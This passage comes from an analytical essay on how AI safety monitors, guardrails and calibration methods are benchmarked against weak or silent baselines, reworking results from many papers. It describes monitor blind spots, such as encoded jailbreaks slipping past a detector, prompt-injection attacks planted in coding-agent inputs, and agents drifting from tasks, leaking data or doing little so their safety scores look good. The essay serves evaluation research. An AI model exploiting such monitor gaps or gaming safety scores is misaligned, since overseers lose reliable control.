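| RLVR + probe | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| RLVR + answer probability | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| *Constant confidence 0.63* | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

RLCR beats the best post-hoc results on AUROC (0.68 against 0.60) and Brier score (0.21 against 0.27). The constant accounts for about four-fifths of RLCR's improvement in Brier score over RLVR. RLCR is still clearly better than the constant, but none of the post-hoc estimators is. The classifiers apparently learned what a wrong answer looks like on HotpotQA, and much of that did not carry over.

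The averages combine datasets with different results. Answer probability has a higher AUROC than RLCR on both mathematics datasets, MATH-500 (0.79 against 0.72) and GSM8K (0.78 against 0.74), but a much lower one on TriviaQA (0.50 against 0.73). RLCR also answered more GSM8K questions correctly than RLVR (86.3% against 80.1%). The baseline's lack of stated confidence cannot explain that gain, because accuracy does not depend on stated confidence.

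Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, this time without post-hoc estimators. The constants can still be calculated from the accuracies:

| Brier score | RLVR | Constant from HotpotQA | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, other domains | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, other domains | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

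On HotpotQA, RLCR matches the constant with one model and does worse with the other. In other domains it does better than the constant with both, as it does with Qwen2.5-7B. The in-domain result, which Damani and colleagues put first in their summary, therefore supports their case less than the out-of-domain results do.

### When the model trains on mathematics

In a second set of experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. RLVR's results here fit the constant-confidence pattern only approximately. Its accuracy was 72.9%, so a constant confidence of 1 would give an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score and ECE of 0.27. The published values are 0.47, 0.28 and 0.26. The fit is worst on MATH-500, where the error rate is 0.41 but the Brier score is 0.44. A constant confidence of 1 cannot produce a Brier score above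 the error rate, so the model must have stated a low confidence for some correct answers.

RLCR's advantage is smaller here. A constant confidence of 0.729 would have an average Brier score of 0.20, which closes three-quarters of the gap between RLVR's 0.28 and RLCR's 0.17. Both classifiers beat RLCR on AUROC (0.78 against 0.67) and Brier score (0.15 against 0.17), and match its ECE of 0.10. RLCR catches up only after a warm-up stage in which the model learns from 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. It then has an AUROC of 0.78, a Brier score of 0.14 and an ECE of 0.08.

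In other domains, RLCR without the warm-up has an AUROC of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.28. The Brier classifier has 0.57 and 0.28, and the constant 0.729 would have a Brier score of 0.29, so the clear out-of-domain lead from the HotpotQA experiment is almost gone. The version with the warm-up does better on both metrics (0.66 and 0.24), but its accuracy is only 43.8%, against 52.5% for RLVR. Damani and colleagues found that this model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 and its Brier score rose to 0.25.

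These calculations are possible because Damani and colleagues published four post-hoc rows, separate results with margins of error for each dataset, and histograms of the confidences. They also say in their abstract that they compared RLCR with trained classifiers. A reader with only the RLVR and RLCR rows could still calculate the constants, but could not tell how well the correctness of RLVR's answers can be predicted from the answers themselves.

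### Is there a second case?

No second paper from 2025 or 2026 has turned up whose baseline fits the formula exactly and which has no post-hoc rows, though several come close. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies no post-hoc estimator to its RLVR model, which has an accuracy of 66.6% and an AUROC of 0.514 on the in-domain test. However, the model's ECE is 0.285, and a constant confidence of 1 would give 0.334, so its stated confidences must have averaged less than 1. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 17.2% for a fine-tuned Llama3-8B with an error rate of 18.7%. Its main comparison has no row for temperature scaling, but the baseline's confidence comes from the probabilities it gives to the answer options, so the baseline is overconfident rather than silent.

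The closest match to a constant confidence of 1 is in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which extends RLCR by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. In one table, an RLVR model trained on HotpotQA has an in-domain accuracy of 56.3%, an AUROC of 0.50, and a Brier score and ECE of 0.43. A constant confidence of 1 would give 0.44 for both metrics. In other domains, the model's accuracy is 39.5% and both metrics are 0.60, which matches a constant confidence of 1 to two decimals. The table has no rows for post-hoc methods. RL-ARC has an in-domain Brier score of 0.24, but always stating the base rate of 56.3% would score 0.246, which is more than nine-tenths of the improvement over RLVR.

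Lee and Lee do include a post-hoc estimator in their main experiment, which trains models on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator has a much higher in-domain AUROC than RL-ARC (0.72 against 0.60) and nearly the same Brier score (0.24 against 0.23). In other domains, its AUROC drops to 0.51, against 0.54 for RL-ARC, and its Brier score is worse (0.31 against 0.26).

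## What happens when the baseline gives fewer, later or different verdicts?

Most guardrails and monitors return a verdict on every case, so their scores as baselines are at least partly real measurements. The evaluator's choices still matter if the benchmark rewards a verdict the baseline cannot give, an earlier warning than it can give, or detection of a harm it was not built to recognise.

### Two verdicts, three labels

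AgentTrust, Yang's program for checking an agent's actions, can return four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Yang tested it on two sets of labelled actions. No action in either set is labelled "review", the verdict AgentTrust returns only for errors and unclear cases.

| Test set | Allow | Warn | Block | Highest accuracy without "warn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | 133 | 38 | 129 | 87.3% |
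| 630 actions | 188 | 98 | 344 | 84.4% |

A baseline that can only allow or block, like Llama-Guard, gets every "warn" action wrong, so its best possible score depends on how many actions the labelers decide deserve a warning.

Two of the baselines that Yang ran have this limit. One is a list of 50 text patterns that match dangerous commands, and the other is NeMo Guardrails, prompted to decide whether an action is safe. Their error rates show that neither got any "warn" actions right. The false-positive rate is the share of "allow" actions that got any other verdict, and the false-negative rate is the share of "block" actions that a method allowed or warned about. On the 300 actions, the pattern list has no false positives, so it got all 133 "allow" actions right. It missed 88.4% of the 129 "block" actions, so it got 15 right. Those 148 correct verdicts account for all of its published 49.3%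 accuracy. NeMo Guardrails got 5 "allow" actions and all 129 "block" actions right, which accounts for all of its published 44.7%. The same calculation reproduces both baselines' published accuracies on the 630 actions.

One of the 50 patterns matches "cat .env", a command that prints a file of passwords and keys. Yang gives this command as an example of an action that deserves a warning. The pattern list catches it but gets no credit, because its verdict is "block" rather than a warning.

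Leaving out the "warn" actions shows how the methods compare where all of them could have given the right answer. The "allow/block" columns below are calculated from the error rates. Like Yang's false-negative rate, they count a "review" verdict on a dangerous action as a catch.

| Method | 300 actions, all | 300, allow/block | 630 actions, all | 630, allow/block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
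| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as prompted judge | 82.3% | 95.0% | 85.1% | 97.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 51.1% | 55.1% | 65.2% |
| Pattern list | 49.3% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 44.9% |

On the larger set, AgentTrust's lead over NeMo Guardrails shrinks from about 40 points to about 30, and its lead over the pattern list shrinks from about 57 to 50. AgentTrust is still far better than either, so the missing verdict accounts for only part of its lead.

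NeMo Guardrails also scores ten points higher on the larger set than on the smaller one, because the larger set has a larger share of dangerous actions. It wrongly flagged even more of the safe actions there (98.4% against 96.2%). It blocked all but three of the 630 actions in the larger set, and blocking all of them would score 54.6%.

The comparison with the prompted judge changes more. Yang let DeepSeek-V3 choose from all four verdicts, yet it scored about as well as a perfect two-verdict baseline would. Most of its errors are on "warn" actions or confuse "block" with "review". On the allow/block actions, it is one point behind AgentTrust on the smaller set and almost three points ahead on the larger one, even though Yang had added rules to AgentTrust for some actions in the larger set that it originally missed.

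On the larger set, AgentTrust missed 22 of the 344 dangerous actions and the judge missed 6, although Yang writes that AgentTrust "dominates on every dimension". AgentTrust's clear advantages are its speed (2 milliseconds per action against 1.3 seconds) and its agreement with the "warn" labels. Yang assigned those labels using a written rubric in which medium risk means "warn". The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, lists the four verdicts but does not explain when a risk calls for a warning and when for a block, so the judge's lower agreement with the labels is hard to interpret.

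The "warn" label also accounts for a drop in accuracy that Yang explains differently. In the combined version of AgentTrust, DeepSeek-V3 gives a second opinion on every action that the rules do not block, and the system keeps the more severe verdict. Accuracy on the larger set fell from 95.4% to 90.5%, a loss of 31 correct verdicts. The combined version raised only 5 more false alarms on that set and caught 21 more dangerous actions, so at least 26 of the 31 lost verdicts must be "warn" actions for which DeepSeek-V3 chose something more severe. Yang attributes the fall to false alarms, on the grounds that both sets contain more safe actions than dangerous ones, but the larger set contains 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones.

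Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the version that misses 22 dangerous actions over the version that misses only one. Yang, however, recommends the combined version where a missed attack would be seriously harmful.

### Warnings that come too late to count

Some benchmarks reward a monitor for raising the alarm early. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict when an AI agent is about to leak data through steps that each look harmless, such as reading customer emails, writing a summary and sending it out. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office tasks. A run becomes a violation when an agent that has accessed sensitive data and used a network tool does something irreversible.

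Their monitor sorts the agent's situation at each step into one of five risk levels. It then looks up how likely a run of the same task type is to reach a violation from that level within a few steps, and raises a flag if the probability is above a threshold. These are the results on 72 test runs, converted from percentages to counts:

| Monitor | Violations detected (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
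|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword monitor | 17 | 19 |
| Prompted judge, current step only | 20 | 13 |
| Prompted judge, with the three latest actions | 22 | 16 |
| SafetyDrift | 36 | 4 |

The first row is an unmonitored model like the one in the invented table, but it comes from a real paper. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe it as a lower bound on detection.

The keyword monitor flags every step that uses a network tool, and every step that runs code with sensitive data. Since a violation by definition requires a network tool, the monitor should raise a flag in almost every violating run, at the latest when the data leaves. It gets credit for detecting only 17 of 38 such runs, so a flag at the violating step evidently does not count as a detection. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the keyword monitor can flag only when the agent calls a dangerous tool, which is "often too late".

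Whether that is too late depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. In their own design, the monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. A keyword monitor in the same position could stop the email that would have leaked the data. It raised 19 false alarms, so it would probably also stop many harmless emails, but that is a different weakness from being late.

The prompted judge has a similar problem, because it is asked at each step whether the current action is a safety violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori are interested in runs whose steps are all safe in isolation, so a judge that answers correctly would not flag them early. A better baseline would be a judge asked whether the run is likely to end in a violation within the next few steps.

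The monitor also knows the type of task, and nothing in the description of the baselines suggests that they do. This turns out to matter a great deal:

| Task type | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

Suppose a rule flags every communication and data-handling task, and no others, before the agent has done anything. It would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori put about a fifth of the runs into the test set and kept the same proportions of task types and violations as in the full set. In a test set with those proportions, the rule would catch 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of 34 safe runs, the same result as the monitor's.

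The monitor's probabilities support the same conclusion. For data handling, the chance of a violation within five steps is between 56% and 67% at every risk level short of a violation. For system administration and debugging, it is below 5% at every level. With any threshold between 5% and 56%, the monitor will flag all data-handling runs and no administration or debugging runs, whatever the agent does. The agent's steps may still affect when the monitor flags a run, which is on average 3.7 steps before the violation. But the 37-point gap in detection between SafetyDrift and the better-informed judge is not evidence that watching the agent helps, because a rule that never watches it would apparently detect violations equally well.

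### Detectors built for other harms

Moderation tools differ in what they count as harmful. Suppose half of the harmful prompts in a benchmark ask for help with building weapons and the other half are hate speech. A perfect hate-speech detector would detect 50% of these prompts, and changing the mix could move that rate anywhere between 0% and 100%.

*Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's safety classifier of the same name, reduces this problem by making the list of harm categories adjustable. The classifier is a language model, so a user can put a different list in its prompt, with or without examples. An evaluator can therefore give it the benchmark's own definition of harm. A service with fixed categories doesn't allow this, so a fair test would have to include only harms that its categories cover. On two existing benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation dataset and ToxicChat, Llama Guard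 did as well as or better than the moderation tools then available.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general models given a one-line prompt clearly did better overall than specialised products at detecting misuse. Researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety organisation, ran the tests in January and February 2025. They asked general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The products included Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and NeMo Guardrails. The benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, which disguise the request to get past a model's safeguards.

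Several of the products specialise in detecting jailbreaks, and some of their results are what you would expect from a jailbreak detector. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the harmful questions asked directly in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Some products flagged every prompt written in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe.

The BELLS score gives 25% weight to detecting harmful jailbreak prompts, 25% to detecting harmful direct prompts, and 50% to avoiding false positives on benign direct prompts. If the last part is one minus the false-positive rate, a perfect jailbreak detector that ignores plain questions scores 0.25 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.75. Flagging everything scores 0.5, and so does flagging nothing. The hot chocolate error does not lower the score, because the score leaves out benign jailbreak prompts. The researchers defend testing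 jailbreak detectors on plain harmful questions on the grounds that a filter in real use has to handle many kinds of threat. That is a good reason if a company wants to know whether one product is enough, but such testing is a poor way to measure how well the product detects jailbreaks.

The results within each product's own speciality are better evidence, and several of them are also bad. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks, but its detection rate fell to 0% when the harmful request was encoded in base64 or hexadecimal, two standard ways of writing text as other characters. Llama Guard 4, a content moderation model that the researchers tested only on direct prompts, did worse than every general model. NeMo Guardrails did best of the specialised products. It works by prompting a general model, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much older than the models it was compared with.

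With the simple prompt, the general-purpose Llama models that the researchers tried produced no harmful-or-benign verdict more than half the time, and the researchers left them out. This avoids filling in missing verdicts, but it also removes the models on which the method failed. The finding that a simple prompt beats specialised products therefore applies only to models that reliably answer it.

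### Qualities a tool was not built to deliver

A comparison can also include metrics that describe the new system's special features. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a framework that watches AI agents for rule violations and can restrict them. The baselines are OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, two tools for recording what software does, each combined with a rule engine called Open Policy Agent. The results come from 1,033 synthetic scenarios:

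| Metric | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Share of detections with a full causal chain | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Share of violations with an early warning | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Share of attempted violations blocked | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The detection rate is a reasonable basis for comparison, since a recording tool with a rule engine can raise an alert. On that measure, MI9 is six points ahead of OpenTelemetry. The gaps are much larger in the other rows, which measure things that MI9 was designed to do and a recording tool was not.

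The clearest mismatch is in the causal chain, which has to run from the agent's reasoning through its decision and action to the outcome. MI9 receives events about the agent's reasoning, such as a change of goal, but neither baseline does, according to the paper's description of the set-up. Both baselines should therefore score zero under the stated definition.

The baselines plausibly score 0.45 and 0.35 because the scoring was looser than the definition. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the logs attributed to the governance tools, and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluated them. The scores therefore depend heavily on a language model's simulation of each tool. Wang and colleagues disclose that the data are synthetic and say that the framework still needs testing in live systems. They also say that all the systems observed the same scenarios, but the comparison is still unequal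 if the baselines never received the reasoning events. Sending those events to Open Policy Agent, with rules written for them, would have shown how much MI9 adds beyond better data.

### Papers that disclose the mismatch

Two papers from 2026 give their readers much more help. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, study agents that gradually depart from the task a user authorised while every single step looks legitimate. Their monitor, RGE, tracks whether the agent is still within its role, pursuing its goal and relying on proper evidence. These are some of the average results:

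| Monitor | F1, agent drifts to another task | F1, agent only seems to make progress | Harmless runs left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| AgentAuditor | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
| RGE | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |
| *Flag every run* | 66.9% | 68.5% | 0% |

The last row is calculated from the numbers of runs in the three test sets. The second column covers runs in which the agent does work that looks useful but doesn't complete the task, or keeps working after completing it.

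AgentSpec enforces user-written rules, which in this test cover file deletion, sending data out over the web and access to system files. The test runs deliberately contain no openly destructive commands, so an F1 of zero was almost inevitable. He and colleagues explain that these rules target other kinds of events. Because the systems "expose different score interfaces", they compared each one at its default settings instead of at equal false-positive rates, and they warn that this "limits causal attribution".

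MAS-Shield shows why that warning is needed. Its F1 in both columns is slightly below what flagging every run would achieve, even though it appears to beat RGE by a wide margin in the second column. He and colleagues adapted it from a defence for groups of cooperating agents and counted a run as flagged if any step was flagged. They report that, under this rule, a false alarm on one step becomes a false alarm for the whole run.

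None of the baselines had to judge, as RGE does, whether the agent was still doing the authorised task. In a preliminary experiment on a different set of runs, He and colleagues did have ordinary language models rate completed runs for departures from role, goal and evidence, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. A judge with that prompt would have been a much stronger baseline in the main comparison than one asked about safety in general, although it would have had to rate unfinished runs to match RGE's task.

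*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that finds AI agents running on company computers without the IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis tested it on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. One baseline recognises known AI products by the names of their program files. It caught none of the synthetic agents, because they are home-made scripts that don't belong to any product. Canale and Soulis say that this baseline fails "by construction", and that it did find the real AI products on the same computer. They give its precision and F1 as "n/a" and leave it out of their precision-recall chart. With scikit-learn's formula, the F1 would have been 0, which would look like a measured failure.

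The other two baselines flag programs that keep an encrypted internet connection open and also run system commands. Three of the harmless workloads, which the paper calls behavioural twins, run the same scripts as the agents and differ only in connecting to an ordinary service, such as a Python package index, instead of an AI provider. These baselines do not check which service a program connects to, so they flagged every twin.

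The evaluator chooses the number of twins, and that number strongly affects precision. The first of these two baselines flagged 9 of the 12 agents and 4 of the 9 harmless workloads, so its precision is 9/13, or 69%. Without the three twins it would be 9/10, or 90%, and with six twins it would be 9/16, or 56%. Canale and Soulis also point out that precision depends on this number. Their program caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless workloads, but they say they had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. They also say the test is too small to rank the detectors.

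## Is it ever fair to count a missing output against the baseline?

Counting a missing output against the baseline can be fair because a system without a monitor catches nothing, which matters to anyone deciding whether to install one. The argument is strong for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because some users' real alternative to a monitor is having none. They can let the agent run commands without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

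Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to check risky actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's first results, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, show that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Its false-positive rate was 0.4% on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. "Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what you're comparing against," Anthropic writes. It calls the classifier a substantial improvement over no checks, but arguably worse than a person carefully reviewing every action.

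With the checks off, nothing stops the agent's dangerous actions, so a 0% in a column headed "dangerous actions stopped" would be true, but nobody needs an experiment to know that. Whether the 0% is a fair baseline depends on the claim. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug trials in Europe, Japan and the United States, distinguishes between testing whether a treatment works and testing how it compares with another. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that the evidence needed in research on deception and other human-like failures of AI depends on the claim, and that researchers without that evidence should claim less.

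### "The system can now do this"

A claim about a new ability needs only a result that an uninformed method could not reach. A rule that blocked 0.4% of all actions at random would stop about 0.4% of the dangerous ones, while auto mode stopped 83%. That difference establishes the ability without a row for the unmonitored agent.

Uninformed answers can score high. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of agent behaviour are safe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) achieved.

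Beating an uninformed method is still a low bar. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, argue that researchers usually know a medical test is better than chance before they begin an accuracy study. They recommend setting minimum rates in advance, based on how doctors will use the test, and requiring the confidence intervals to lie above them. In their example, researchers wanted rules for recognising streptococcal sore throat in children to reach 85% on both sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). One rule failed because its confidence intervals extended below the minimums, even though its estimated rates exceeded both.

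The same difficulty would apply to auto mode. With only 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 70% to 91%. A company that required at least 80% could not yet conclude that auto mode met the requirement.

### "It does this better"

A claim to be better needs a rival that gives verdicts on the same cases. For auto mode, the obvious rival is a person who approves or rejects each action. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. These counts follow from the published totals:

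| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, and the human testers blocked 13.6%. Its lead over human review, the real alternative, is about 75 points, only a little smaller than its 89-point lead over no review.

But the testers may have been a weak baseline. ICH warns that a drug can look worse than its competitor because the trial used too low a dose, and the testers may similarly have paid too little attention. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. The study shows that auto mode beats inattentive review, which may well be the usual kind, since users approve 97% of requests, but it does not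 show that auto mode beats a careful engineer. The reported figures also leave out how many harmless commands auto mode and the testers would each have stopped.

The miss rate also depends on which cases are tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a rate much higher than 17%, partly because auto mode does not check some file edits.

### "Adding it makes deployment safer"

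A monitor can detect danger well and still prevent little harm, for example if the agent rarely causes any or finds another way to cause it when the monitor blocks an action. Similarly, an accurate diagnostic test may do little to improve patients' health. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* describes trials that randomly assign patients to a new test or an existing one and then measure their health after treatment. The equivalent for AI agents is to run the same agent with and without the monitor and measure an outcome that is observable in both cases.

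*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used this design to test six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models acted as assistants in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. In most runs, the user asked for something the assistant was not allowed to do, often with a jailbreak. Written rules defined which tool calls were forbidden.

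Each scenario ran in three modes. In unmonitored mode, no rules were active. In observe mode, a program logged violations but never intervened, and the model saw exactly what it would have seen without the program. In enforce mode, the program blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call, which they scored before any blocking. They counted a leak if the model attempted such a call and personal data appeared in its reply. These are the results with a neutral system prompt:

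| Mode compared with unmonitored | Outcome | Difference across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Runs with no forbidden attempt | At most 2.7 points, none significant |
| Enforce | Runs with no forbidden attempt | At most 4.5 points, none significant |
| Enforce | Leaks | 6 to 31 points fewer, all significant |

The first result is unsurprising, because the models had no way to notice observe mode, but it is a useful check that the measuring instrument does not disturb what it measures. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 points. Blocking may therefore have discouraged some attempts. The third result is good evidence that enforcement made the system safer.

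A table of "forbidden calls blocked" would have shown 0% without enforcement and 100% with it, because the program blocks exactly the calls the rules forbid. Enforcement looks less effective when measured by leaks. For GLM-4.7, the leak rate averaged 57% over the three modes and was 31 points lower with enforcement than without monitoring. If observe mode had the same rate as unmonitored mode, enforcement lowered the rate from about 67% to about 36%. More than half of the leaks remained, presumably through routes the rules did not cover.

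The measurement and the intervention happen at different times, but the same rules define which calls count as forbidden and which ones the program blocks. A harmful series of individually permitted calls would therefore count as safe in every mode. The rules also misfired in 147 of 3,887 runs with legitimate requests (3.8%), and DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of those errors.

An agent can also get a good safety score by doing very little. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A fair test of a monitor should also report how much useful work the agent completes.

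A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows that a baseline without a monitor can be informative when the comparison measures actual outcomes, such as whether attacks succeed. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read, and tried 72 such attacks ten times each. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's automatic reviewer switched on, the rates were 5.83% and zero. A table of detection rates would have listed both unguarded systems at 0%, hiding the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol had much more to gain from a guard than Anthropic's models, which had almost nothing to gain.

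Evidence from real use is more relevant but harder to interpret. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the pipeline may flag different kinds of session in each mode.

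### Two objections to repairing the baseline

If a claim requires comparison with another method and the baseline gives no verdict or confidence score, an evaluator can add a simple method to the baseline that produces one. One objection is that nobody uses the modified baseline. A company that runs its agent without a monitor wants to know what the new monitor would change, and comparing the monitor with an improvised alternative doesn't show that.

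The remedy is to report both versions. ICH recommends a similar design, the three-arm trial, in which patients receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo. Comparing the new drug with the placebo measures its effect, and comparing it with the established drug shows what it adds. The established drug should also beat the placebo, which would confirm that the trial can detect an effective treatment. An AI version would compare an unmonitored agent, the same agent with a prompted judge, and the same agent with the new monitor, on an outcome such as successful attacks.

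This does not fully answer the objection. The experiment now produces two gains, and the authors still choose which one to put in the abstract. They also choose how to repair the baseline, and a carelessly prompted judge would make the new monitor look better by comparison, just as giving the older drug at too low a dose makes a new drug look better.

The other objection is that the repair uses resources the original baseline did not have, such as labelled examples, computing power or access to the model's weights. Researchers can answer this by reporting those resources and giving the new method the same ones. This works well when the repair needs few resources. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for local language use, obtains a confidence score from the probability of the model's first word, "safe" or "unsafe". The calculation takes almost no computing power, but it requires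 access to the model's word probabilities.

Commercial guardrails often return only a verdict, which makes that repair impossible even with extra labels or computing power. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tries to estimate from outside whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. In one version, GPT-5.4 makes this judgement after reading the input, the verdict and ten labelled examples. For the small guardrail Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, GPT-5.4's judgements were correct 84% of the time, averaged over 13 datasets. Assuming that the guardrail was always right would have been correct 58% of the time.

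That is a large improvement, but much of it may come from GPT-5.4's own ability to recognise harmful input. A paper that uses this repaired baseline should also give the new method access to GPT-5.4 and include GPT-5.4 alone in the results table. A small classifier that read a numerical representation of the text was cheaper to run but reached only 73%. It reached 59%, hardly better than trusting every verdict, when the representation was scrambled to protect users' privacy.

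Equal budgets are also impossible when the new method is a probe and the baseline is a closed model, because nobody outside the company can read the closed model's activations. Faulkner and colleagues used open guardrails as stand-ins for closed ones. This allows a controlled comparison, but the results may not apply to the closed products. If researchers do compare the probe with the closed model, they should say that part of the gain may come from better access.

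### How to print an empty cell

Sometimes there is no way to get the measured quantity from a baseline, and its cell in the results table should stay empty. GPT-5.4's interface did not provide word probabilities for its verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues left it out of their calibration and AUROC analysis and explained why. Some baselines in *Llama Guard* (2023) also gave no probabilities, so the paper compared them on precision, detection rate and F1 instead of the area under the precision-recall curve, which requires a score.

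Official statisticians have rules for this. The Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022), guidance for British government tables, distinguishes "not applicable" from "not available" and advises against "NA", which could mean either. It reserves 0 for true zeros and recommends explaining any shorthand above the table. StatsWales' *Shorthand for labelling data values* defines "not applicable" as a combination for which no data value is possible. Applied to AI safety tables, the rules would look like this:

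| What happened | Entry |
|---|---|
| The baseline gives no verdicts | Detection rate: not applicable |
| The baseline gives verdicts, but the researchers could not run it | Detection rate: not available |
| The baseline ran and flagged nothing | Detection rate: 0%; precision: undefined |

"Undefined" should be a separate label because it describes a calculation that failed on real data. A robotics paper, *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), uses a safety score that divides by a measure of the unwanted contact the baseline robot policy causes. On one task there was so little contact that the denominator was zero in 727 of 2,000 random resamples of the data. The paper reports those scores as undefined rather than substituting another measure or adding a small number to the denominator.

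A note should give the reason for each empty cell, for example "this model has no monitor and returns no verdicts". Authors should also check their bold type, which conventionally marks the best result in a column. If the unmonitored model's entry in the invented table becomes "not applicable", the new monitor's 90% is the only number in its column and should not be bold. If the table also includes the ordinary chatbot's 84%, the 90% can be bold because it is the better of two measured results.

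## How can methods with different outputs be compared on one scale?

If a method can't produce the measured quantity, leaving its table cell empty is accurate but doesn't help anyone choose between that method and another. Researchers who work on image classifiers had this problem when they tried to detect wrong predictions. The usual approach gives each prediction a confidence score, so that a person can check the ones with low scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found four research fields with this goal, using metrics that were "by design restricted to certain methods".

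Researchers in one of four fields measured how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, usually with the AUROC. Those in another used log loss and the Brier score, which require class probabilities and so cannot evaluate scores such as an image's distance from the training data. A third group tested whether a score could detect unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the classifier got them wrong. In the fourth field, selective classification, researchers measured the errors that remain after the least confident predictions are handed to a person. Three quite similar methods had never been included in the same comparison.

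Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the fields need a single metric that works for any confidence score and accounts for each method's effect on the classifier. That effect matters because many methods change how the classifier is trained, and so change which predictions are wrong.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, and its fifth, seventh and eighth most confident are wrong. Of the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence in 14, so the AUROC is 0.67. Now suppose a new training method leaves all ten confidences unchanged but makes the two least confident answers wrong as well. Of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, 24 are now in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.96. The model is less accurate, but its failure detection looks much better because the new errors are easy to detect.

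### The risk-coverage curve

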